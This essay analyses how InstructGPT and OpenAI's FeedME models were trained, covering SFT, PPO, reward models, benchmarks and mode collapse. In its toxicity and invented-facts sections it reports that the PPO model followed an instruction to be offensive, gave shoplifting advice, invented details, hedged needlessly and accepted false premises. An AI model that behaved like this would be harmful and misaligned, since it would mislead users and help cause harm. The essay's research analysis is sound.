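Even then, the best point to stop training depends on how people will use the model. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), models got 100 attempts at each programming problem, and one success counted as solving it. On this measure, the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best. The differences were small. On one benchmark, models solved 88.4 per cent of the problems after one or two epochs and 87.2 per cent after three. But the result fits the example above. A model that nearly always begins with A gains little from a second attempt, so overconfidence does more harm when variety is useful.

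Sixteen epochs is a lot by later standards, partly because later datasets are much bigger. Kopiczko and colleagues note that Olmo 3 was trained for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and DeepSeek-R1 for two or three on a large curated set.

### A million examples from public datasets

OpenAI could have avoided most of the writing by using public data. In 2021, two groups added instructions to existing datasets for language tasks such as classification and question answering. Wei and colleagues produced FLAN, and Sanh and colleagues produced T0.

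Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. They used the reward model to choose which version to keep, as they had with their own supervised model. Both chosen versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of InstructGPT demonstrations. For FLAN, the reward model's scores had levelled off after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

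Labellers rated the FLAN and T0 models above GPT-3 with an ordinary prompt, and about level with GPT-3 when its prompt included well-chosen examples. In direct comparisons with the supervised model trained on demonstrations, labellers chose the FLAN model's answer 30 per cent of the time and the T0 model's 27 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues call the two models slightly worse than their supervised model, but the gap seems larger than that.

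They offer two explanations. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and answering questions with a known answer. Those tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. It is also hard to build a public dataset as varied as what real users type.

The first explanation is less convincing for the demonstrations because the percentages come from the reward model's prompts, and customers wrote 80 per cent of those. Labellers wrote most of the SFT prompts, and the short answers suggest that these also included many classification tasks and simple questions. Variety may therefore have been the more important difference, but the experiment can't separate the two because the FLAN and T0 data differed from the demonstrations in both ways.

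The test also favoured OpenAI's data, because its prompts came from OpenAI's customers and its judges followed OpenAI's idea of a good answer, as had the writers of the demonstrations. The result is good evidence that a small set of purpose-written answers can suit a company's users better than a very large set of academic tasks. It does not show that academic tasks are useless, and Ouyang and colleagues expect that the most general instruction-following model would use both kinds of data.

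### The cost in computation

The supervised stage was a very small part of the total computation. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations per second for a whole day. For the models with 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues give these figures:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
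| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO-ptx, a version of reinforcement learning in which the model also keeps training on some of its pretraining text. PPO-ptx took about 12 times as much computation as SFT. This comparison leaves out the labellers' work and the trial runs, but Ouyang and colleagues report that even with these included, the cost was only a fraction of GPT-3's.

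This training used little computation and data, which OpenAI took as evidence that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That is plausible for many of the tasks, since GPT-3 could often do them with a carefully worded prompt. But the evidence is indirect, because a few examples can also teach a model something new, such as the browser commands in WebGPT. The LIMA experiment in 2023 tested the idea more directly by using just 1,000 demonstrations.

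## Early 2022: what the supervised model gave to reinforcement learning

The supervised model trained for 16 epochs was a baseline that showed how good a model could get from demonstrations alone. Reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model.

### The model that started PPO

To make the starting model, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10 per cent pretraining data mixed in. They compared three to five learning rates at each model size and picked one that gave a low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. For the baseline, they had relied on the reward model's scores instead.

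A model trained for fewer epochs keeps more variety in its answers, which helps reinforcement learning because a policy can learn only from the answers it generates. OpenAI generated about 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. Suppose labellers would prefer answers that begin with a particular word. A heavily trained model that begins with that word 5 per cent of the time would never do so in eight answers for about two-thirds of such prompts, compared with fewer than one in 100 for a lightly trained model that begins with it 45 per cent of the time. This is a likely reason for stopping early, although Ouyang and colleagues explain only their use of pretraining data, which they found helpful for PPO.

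They also tested how much the starting model mattered. They trained versions for one or two epochs with 0, 10 or 50 per cent pretraining data, ran PPO from each and had labellers rate the resulting models' answers from 1 to 7. Only the 10 per cent mixture stood out, and they concluded that PPO did not seem sensitive to these choices.

The test covered a narrow range that excluded the 16-epoch baseline and GPT-3 without any demonstrations, so it can't show whether either would have been a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Researchers returned to the question in 2025 and 2026, testing whether a supervised model with better scores leads to a better final model.

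### How reinforcement learning used the supervised stage

The starting model first had to write answers worth scoring. GPT-3 often continued a request with more requests, and a policy can't learn much from a reward model's comparison of two failed answers.

PPO can also depend on whether the supervised model has learned to stop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's earlier Reddit summarising project with openly available models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They took the reward model's score at the token that marks the end of the summary, and PPO did not use the score if that token was missing. Many developers also use this end token as padding to make all the examples in a batch the same length. Because the loss leaves out padding, it then leaves out the real end token too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang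 and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

The starting model was also the reference for the KL penalty. The penalty requires reproducible probabilities, so Huang and colleagues switched off dropout in every stage. With dropout on, the same model would assign the same answer a different probability each time, and the penalty would partly measure noise.

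Labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for the reward model, so its training prompts gave somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before removing ties. Supervised models also generated most of these outputs, and PPO models generated the rest. The reward model therefore learned mainly to tell better supervised answers from worse ones, and its scores are probably less reliable for answers that a supervised model would rarely generate.

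The supervised model was less important as a starting point for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe starting from the supervised model and replacing its last layer, but their final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly for question answering and reading comprehension. They attribute this choice mostly to the project's history, and got similar results when they started from the supervised model or from plain GPT-3.

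Finally, the reward was shifted so that the demonstrations scored 0 on average, as Stiennon and colleagues had done with the summaries written by Reddit posters. If an answer scores 1, the reward model predicts that labellers would prefer it to a demonstration with an average score about 73 per cent of the time. This makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't affect which answers PPO favours.

### The PPO objective

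In each round of training, the policy wrote answers to 512 customer prompts and the reward model scored them. After 500 rounds, training ended. PPO-ptx, the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also trained on eight pretraining examples for every answer. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(z)\right]$$

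The first $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over customers' prompts $x$ and the policy's own answers $y$, and the second is an average over passages $z$ of pretraining text. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. Plain PPO has the same objective with $\gamma$ set to zero.

The first average is of the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The penalty is zero when training begins because the policy starts as $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the two-epoch model. The last term rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary text, as in pretraining.

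Suppose the policy writes a 60-token answer, and training has multiplied the probability of each token by about 1.65. The logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the log-probability of the whole answer has risen by 60 × 0.5 = 30, and the penalty is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. If the reward model scores the answer 1.5, its reward after the penalty is 0.9. An answer with a score of 1.0 and an unchanged probability would have no penalty, so PPO would favour it despite its lower score.

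A penalty of 0.6 is small for making an answer about 10 trillion times as likely. The change is worthwhile if it raises the score by more than 0.6. At a difference of 0.6, the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 65 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore leaves the policy a lot of freedom, but stops it from making enormous changes for tiny gains.

Labellers' ratings confirmed that the strength of the penalty mattered, even with pretraining text in the mixture. Ratings were best when $\beta$ was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. At 2, the answer in the example would lose 60 points, so the policy could hardly move away from the supervised model. At 0, only the pretraining term and PPO's limit on each update would restrain the policy. The poor result at 0 suggests that the supervised model was useful throughout training, not just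 at the start.

### Which answers labellers preferred

Labellers liked GPT-3's answers least. GPT-3 did better with a prompt that included examples of following instructions, the supervised baseline did better still, and the models trained with PPO did best. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to these preferences.

The prompt for GPT-3 came from a small competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for their two best prompts. The prompt that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score won.

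In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, to GPT-3 with the winning prompt 71 per cent of the time, and to the supervised baseline 73 per cent of the time. The last two figures are too close to show that the baseline was better than the prompted GPT-3. But when labellers compared those two models directly, they more often preferred the baseline. Training on demonstrations improved on a good prompt, but PPO seems to have helped more.

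Not all of that improvement can be credited to reinforcement learning. PPO did not start from the baseline, so the comparison is between two different models derived from GPT-3. The test prompts also came from customers, as did all of PPO's training prompts but few of the prompts in the SFT data. Some of the 73 per cent may therefore come from training on more realistic requests. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed a similar number of demonstrations for customers' prompts.

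### True answers that say nothing

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" is never false, but it isn't informative.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models with a prompt that contained six example questions and answers. They then added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

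| TruthfulQA answers | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, examples only | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative, examples only | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| True, with the instruction | 43.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| True and informative, with the instruction | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

With the instruction, 85.2 per cent of the supervised model's answers were true, but only 20.6 per cent were both true and informative. Nearly two-thirds were therefore true but uninformative, so the score for truth alone would make the model look far more knowledgeable than it was.

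However, the supervised model was roughly following the instruction, which reduced the share of false answers from 48.5 to 14.8 per cent. The share of true and informative answers fell much less, from 27.1 to 20.6 per cent. The model withheld far more wrong answers than right ones, which is a good tradeoff for some uses. GPT-3 with the same instruction still gave false answers 56 per cent of the time.

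SFT therefore taught the model to follow an instruction about when to answer, but hardly changed how often it gave a correct and useful answer. PPO seems to have changed that rate a great deal. When the PPO model was given examples but no instruction, almost all of its true answers were also informative. Oddly, adding the instruction reduced PPO-ptx's share of true answers from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent.

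The size of PPO's improvement is doubtful. Other language models, trained for the purpose, judged whether these answers were true and informative. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models. When people judged the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was significant but small, and the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The TruthfulQA scores OpenAI published for all model sizes combined were 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 for SFT and 0.413 for InstructGPT. These also show no benefit from SFT alone, and a much smaller gain from PPO than the table does.

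### The alignment tax

Training a model to follow instructions can make it worse at other tasks. The researchers call this loss an *alignment tax*, and they worried that developers would avoid a method with a high tax. They measured it on public tests, including these four:

- SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer.
- DROP asks questions that require some reasoning about a passage, often with numbers.
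- HellaSwag asks the model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description.
- The translation test uses sentences in French that the model has to put into English.

For each test, the models received prompts with and without worked examples. At 175 billion parameters they scored as follows, with higher numbers being better:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
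| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

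SFT itself also lowered some benchmark scores, but mostly by small amounts. The exception was DROP without examples in the prompt, where the supervised model scored 12 points below GPT-3. With examples, it scored slightly above GPT-3, so it had probably kept the ability but no longer answered in the expected form without them. On QuAC, which tests answering questions in a conversation about a passage, SFT raised the score without examples from 42.6 to 45.2.

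Plain PPO lost much more performance, and worked examples did not eliminate the loss. It scored 14 points below the supervised baseline on SQuADv2 with examples, and more than 8 points below that baseline in translation.

Style may explain some of this loss. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that wrote "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would be right, but only 3 of its 12 words would match, for a score of about 40 out of 100. A policy trained to please labellers may well answer in full sentences. It is hard to tell how much of PPO's loss comes from this, since examples of short answers in the prompt should have helped more than they did.

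The researchers' remedy was PPO-ptx. In experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. A larger $\gamma$ also lowered the reward model's scores, but labellers' ratings did not depend much on the exact value of $\gamma$.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining data. The researchers set $\gamma$ to zero, used the original GPT-3 as the reference and raised $\beta$ as high as 2, 100 times its usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect the model's behavior on other kinds of text. Pretraining data covers a much wider range.

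OpenAI announced that mixing in pretraining data "minimizes" the alignment tax. This claim is fair for SQuADv2 with examples, where PPO-ptx matched GPT-3, and for HellaSwag, where it did better, but too generous for DROP without examples, where PPO-ptx scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. Ouyang and colleagues are more careful, and acknowledge that PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

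The baseline's scores probably also overstate how much performance the PPO models had already lost through SFT. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long as usual, and its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. The 16-epoch baseline of the same size had scored well below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, so the two-epoch model that PPO started from had probably lost less.

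### Respectful and offensive instructions

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings, some of them offensive, for a model to complete. An automatic service called Perspective API then scores how toxic each completion is, from 0 to 1. The researchers used the openings on their own, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use the most biased and offensive language possible. At 175 billion parameters, the average scores were:

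| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

When the models were instructed to be respectful, nearly all of the PPO model's improvement over GPT-3 came from SFT. When they were instructed to be offensive, the SFT model's output was slightly less toxic than GPT-3's, but the PPO model's was far more toxic.

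The supervised model's score differed by only 0.06 between the two instructions, about as much as GPT-3's, while PPO's differed by 0.22. The supervised model may therefore have been safer here partly because it was worse at following instructions. Human judges also found its completions the least toxic, but they found them the least plausible and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have written very short or degenerate text.

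The PPO model was predictably obedient because labellers were told to put helpfulness first when they judged the training data. In one example, chosen to show the problem, the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gave advice, while GPT-3 continued with a list of other questions.

SFT also made the model more certain on CrowS-Pairs, a test of bias that uses pairs of sentences differing in a detail such as a person's name. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The average was 0.41 for GPT-3, 0.24 for SFT and 0.33 for PPO. If all the pairs had the same entropy, GPT-3's average would correspond to a split of about 92 to 8 and SFT's to about 96 to 4.

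The researchers use low entropy as a sign of bias but note that the models' choices seemed more certain whether or not the favoured sentence was a stereotype. The result therefore fits the overconfidence expected after 16 epochs better than a change in bias. Entropy was back at 0.41 for PPO-ptx, which kept training on ordinary text.

### Invented facts, hedging and the source of each fault

Labellers also checked for invented facts in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information in the prompt. In OpenAI's published results, which combine all model sizes, GPT-3 invented facts in 41.4 per cent of its answers, the supervised model in 7.8 per cent and InstructGPT in 17.2 per cent. The improvement over GPT-3 came with SFT, and InstructGPT's rate was more than twice the supervised model's, although both OpenAI's announcement and the paper emphasise that InstructGPT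 invented facts less often than GPT-3. The paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21 per cent, which would put it even further above the supervised model's.

The supervised model probably did well partly because it had learned from short answers, which leave less room for made-up information. Tasks of this kind were also more common in its training prompts (27 per cent) than in the reward model's (19 per cent).

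One prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeller's demonstration listed nine ingredients, with a typing error in the first. InstructGPT's list was neater, but it put a baking instruction at the top and included quantities that were not in the recipe, such as a pound of beef and eight zucchini. A labeller comparing two such lists might well prefer the one with quantities, especially without checking the recipe. If that happened often, the reward model would have learned to favour invented detail. This is a guess, but it would explain why a model that labellers preferred overall also made up more facts.

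Ouyang and colleagues think another fault, excessive hedging, came from the comparisons. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, then listed several possibilities. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspect that labellers therefore preferred cautious answers, and that the reward model learned to score hedging highly even when the answer was obvious.

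InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model produced several theories, followed by a statement that no scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this tendency to the small number of such prompts in the training data. Either training stage could have been responsible, since more demonstrations of how to correct a false premise might have helped as much as more comparisons.

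Labellers considered 81.1 per cent of GPT-3's answers appropriate for a customer assistant, 88.0 per cent of the supervised model's and 90.2 per cent of InstructGPT's, so SFT accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. Demonstrations alone were enough to make the model attempt the task, keep to the information in the prompt and adopt a suitable tone. Their main drawback was that the model gave thin answers and was overconfident in its wording. PPO made the answers more informative and more responsive to the user's request, which labellers clearly valued, but it also made the model invent information more often, hedge more and comply more readily with harmful requests, and it caused most of the alignment tax.

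## 2022: the deployed models trained on samples rated 7 out of 7

For most of 2022, the instruction-following models that OpenAI sold were trained with SFT on demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7, a method OpenAI called FeedME. The models had not gone through reinforcement learning, but many users, including AI researchers, thought they were using the PPO models from the InstructGPT paper.

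### How OpenAI trained each model

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, it made the models the default in its API and called RLHF their core technique. In a footnote, it said that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method, which a forthcoming publication would describe.

OpenAI published the explanation near the end of the year, in an index of models for researchers. It has since taken the index offline, but readers quoted it at the time. Jérémy Scheurer wrote in an online comment that, according to the index, text-davinci-002 was a FeedME model and OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* cites the index and describes the two models the same way. Scale supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003.

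| Model | Base model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a newer model | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |

The first row agrees with Ouyang and colleagues' statement in the InstructGPT paper that the early versions on the API were trained only on demonstrations. The index also listed two smaller FeedME models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001.

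"Slightly different" was an understatement, because FeedME has no reward model and no reinforcement learning, although both methods use the same labellers' work. A later online post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of lying for ten months. One reply objects that OpenAI never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, although it did little to correct the impression. The footnote supports the reply, but the announcement was still misleading because it presented results for PPO models as the reason to use models that OpenAI had trained differently.

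### From a labelling session to a training set

InstructGPT's labellers rated the outputs for a prompt before ranking them, so a single session could supply data for both RLHF and FeedME. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings. For FeedME, it fine-tuned a base model with the SFT loss on the outputs rated 7 out of 7 and the demonstrations written by labellers.

This account of FeedME is based on the index's one-sentence description. The January footnote about using the same data suggests that the ratings came from these sessions, but OpenAI did not say so directly.

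The InstructGPT paper mentions a similar method only as an idea for future research. It suggests "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data". OpenAI was probably already selling models trained this way when the paper came out.

FeedME was much easier to run than PPO because it needed no new training code and could not exploit errors in a reward model. However, a rating of 7 was usually one person's opinion, because OpenAI saved money by having a single labeller judge most of the comparisons. If OpenAI selected FeedME samples from the same sessions without adjusting for differences between labellers, a generous labeller would have contributed more training samples than a strict one.

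OpenAI never published the number of samples rated 7, the acceptance rate or the share of demonstrations in the mixture. It also published no ablation of the threshold, such as a comparison with a model trained on samples rated 6 or higher. As a rough guide to the possible scale, if labellers rated four to nine outputs for each of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, they rated between about 133,000 and 299,000 outputs.

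| If this share earned a 7 | Samples for FeedME | Demonstrations in the SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,600 to 15,000 | 12,725 |
| 20% | 27,000 to 60,000 | 12,725 |

In the earlier Reddit project, labellers had rated 20 per cent of the supervised model's summaries 7 out of 7, so the higher figure is plausible. In that case, most of the training answers would have come from models. At 5 per cent, the two sources would have been about equal.

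### Learning from earlier models

Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, later said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. This makes FeedME partly *distillation*, training one model to imitate the outputs of another.

In plain distillation, the new model learns from whatever the old model writes. FeedME kept only the outputs that labellers considered excellent, so the new model could become better than the average of the models it learned from. It could also learn from the human demonstrations, but the samples could only teach it answers that some earlier model had already produced.

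Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. If some were PPO models, as in the InstructGPT comparisons, they would have supplied a disproportionate share of the 7s, because labellers preferred their answers. For example, if PPO models wrote 20 per cent of the outputs and earned a 7 twice as often as the supervised models, they would have supplied a third of the samples. A FeedME model could then pick up habits that came from reinforcement learning without being trained that way itself.

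DeepMind used a similar method for GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and quotes a web page as evidence (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). The researchers first generated sample answers by prompting a base model with a few worked examples. Labellers then judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers ran SFT on the samples that passed both tests, then trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning.

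GopherCite's two criteria are easier to interpret than a 7 for overall quality. A well-written answer could still fail if its quotation did not support it. Labellers found the final system's answers both plausible and supported 80 per cent of the time on a set of factual questions, and 67 per cent on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". But these figures also reflect later training and selection, so they do not show how much the filtered samples contributed. The criteria also do not guarantee truth, since a web page can support a false answer.

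### FeedME compared with PPO

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. It used the same base model as text-davinci-002, so the two offer a rough comparison of PPO and FeedME. Scale tested both soon afterwards.

In one test, the models had to classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labelled reviews in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6 per cent of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2 per cent. The difference of 11 reviews could easily be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 did more than 30 per cent better than text-davinci-002, and about as well as text-davinci-002 had with examples. The FeedME model, text-davinci-002, could therefore do the task but relied more on examples to show what the user wanted.

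The PPO model was also better at writing rhyming poems. Its summaries of the openings of 60 Wikipedia articles were about 65 per cent longer. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002.

These results resemble those in the InstructGPT paper, where PPO added detail to sparse answers. But they are weaker evidence about the training methods, because OpenAI may also have used more or newer feedback for text-davinci-003 and because Scale had a commercial interest in the new model.

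### The same answer every time

On 8 November 2022, before most people knew about FeedME, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, described strangely repetitive answers from text-davinci-002. Its author wrote under the name Janus. *Mode collapse* is a term from image generation, where a model may produce only a few kinds of picture. Here it meant a strong bias towards particular answers.

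When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer and that it was up to the individual to decide. It often assigned a probability above 99 per cent to a single next token. Many similar questions, such as whether AIs are real, got almost the same reply. GPT-3's answers varied much more.

Janus also asked both models for a random number between 0 and 100. GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than other numbers. In one test, 97 was by far the most likely answer from text-davinci-002, and across various prompts the model gave its most likely number a probability of roughly 10 to 70 per cent. When Janus asked it to report the roll of a fair die, its most likely answer was the highest number.

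The model could still vary its answers. When a prompt looked like a Python programming session, the model spread its probability over the numbers more evenly than GPT-3 did. Mode collapse was most common with questions and instructions, the formats that dominated its fine-tuning data. However, it also appeared in stories written in the style of the internet forum 4chan, in which the narrator kept leaving soon after the story began. OpenAI probably had few demonstrations of such stories.

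Changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a program chooses tokens, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. The answers about bugs hardly changed at 1.4 and turned into nonsense at 1.9. In another test, Janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue. The model usually adapted to the change for a sentence or so and then returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

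Some of this consistency is desirable. If a model is 80 per cent sure that a statement is true, a user would rather always read "probably" than read "yes" four times out of five and "no" otherwise. But a preference for 97 doesn't help a user who wants a random number. Ratings can't correct this preference, because a labeller sees one answer at a time and 97 is as good as any other number.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. That was a natural guess, since reinforcement learning rewards a policy for concentrating on answers that score well. Janus also reported an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model trained so hard to produce positive text that its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

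Within two weeks, Janus added a correction stating that, according to several credible sources, text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had pointed this out. The observations in *Mysteries of mode collapse* were still valid, but they described a model trained with SFT.

### Whether SFT caused the repetition or copied it

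At least two things could explain why a FeedME model became so repetitive. The fine-tuning itself might have made it overconfident, as happened with InstructGPT's supervised models after many passes over the same answers. Or the samples rated 7 might already have been repetitive because PPO models wrote some of them, and the model learned the pattern through SFT.

In March 2023, another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argued against the second explanation. It compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with their base model. The PPO model did not share the preference for 97, and across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently the least certain. The post argued that if RLHF models were not especially repetitive, their samples probably weren't the cause.

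This argument has a gap because text-davinci-003 can't have been one of the earlier models that supplied the samples. OpenAI released it after text-davinci-002, and an older PPO model might have behaved differently.

The post also suggested that RLHF might preserve variety because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base model, while ordinary SFT has no such penalty. But InstructGPT's penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model, so it would not have restored any variety that SFT had already removed.

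Readers of the post also objected that the comparison looked at how certain each model was about its next token, when a model can choose among many words and still say the same thing. The wedding stories, for example, may have varied a lot before they reached the wedding. One commenter who had spent hours writing poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive and said it kept producing rhyme and greeting-card sentiment. Another pointed out that the post had originally used the wrong base model, an error its author then corrected.

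*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect more collapse from RLHF. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that gets the highest possible reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the supervised model gives two answers, A and B, equal probability, and 60 per cent of labellers prefer A. A reward model that fits their comparisons scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), so at the optimum of the reinforcement learning objective the odds of A are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so a 60 per cent preference among labellers becomes a 98 per cent probability of A. InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 would make the odds hundreds of millions to one, although PPO stops long before it reaches this optimum.

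One round of FeedME has a milder effect. If labellers give a 7 to 60 per cent of the A answers and 40 per cent of the B answers, the training set will be 60 per cent A, and a model that imitates it exactly will write A 60 per cent of the time. If that model then supplies the samples for another round, the next model will write A 69 per cent of the time. After ten rounds the probability is 98 per cent, the same as for RLHF with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Selection repeated often enough can therefore cause collapse without reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not say how many generations of models lay behind text-davinci-002, so we can't tell from this calculation what happened to that model.

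### Measuring diversity stage by stage

Later researchers avoided this uncertainty by using models with known training histories. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) analysed each stage of RLHF and found that RLHF models handled new kinds of input better than SFT models, especially when the inputs were very different from the training data. However, the RLHF models' outputs were much less diverse on a variety of measures, both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts.

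Best-of-*n* selection limits this kind of narrowing. Choosing the best of 16 answers makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely as before, however high its score, whereas reinforcement learning has no fixed limit.

Other studies traced the loss of diversity to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each step of training and, for creative tasks, attributed the loss to the reward-based step. Research on reasoning tasks instead pointed to SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue that the training data may explain the disagreement. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released it at every stage of training, and drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They measured diversity by using a program to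 represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then averaging the distance between pairs of answers.

The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points of the base model's diversity. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
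|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

For Think, which reasons at length before it answers, nearly all of the loss of variety came at the SFT stage. Its 2.3 million SFT examples were the outputs of just two other models. Think is the closest of these cases to FeedME, and it shows that a severe loss of variety can accompany SFT on other models' answers before any reinforcement learning.

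SFT can also restore variety. The developers started Instruct's SFT stage from the Think model that had already lost 62 per cent of its variety, and trained it on answers from a wider range of sources. On a typical task, Instruct recovered about 40 per cent of what Think had lost. The effect of SFT on variety therefore depends on the data, but it is less certain that the number of sources made the difference, because Instruct's data also left out the long reasoning and included other tasks.

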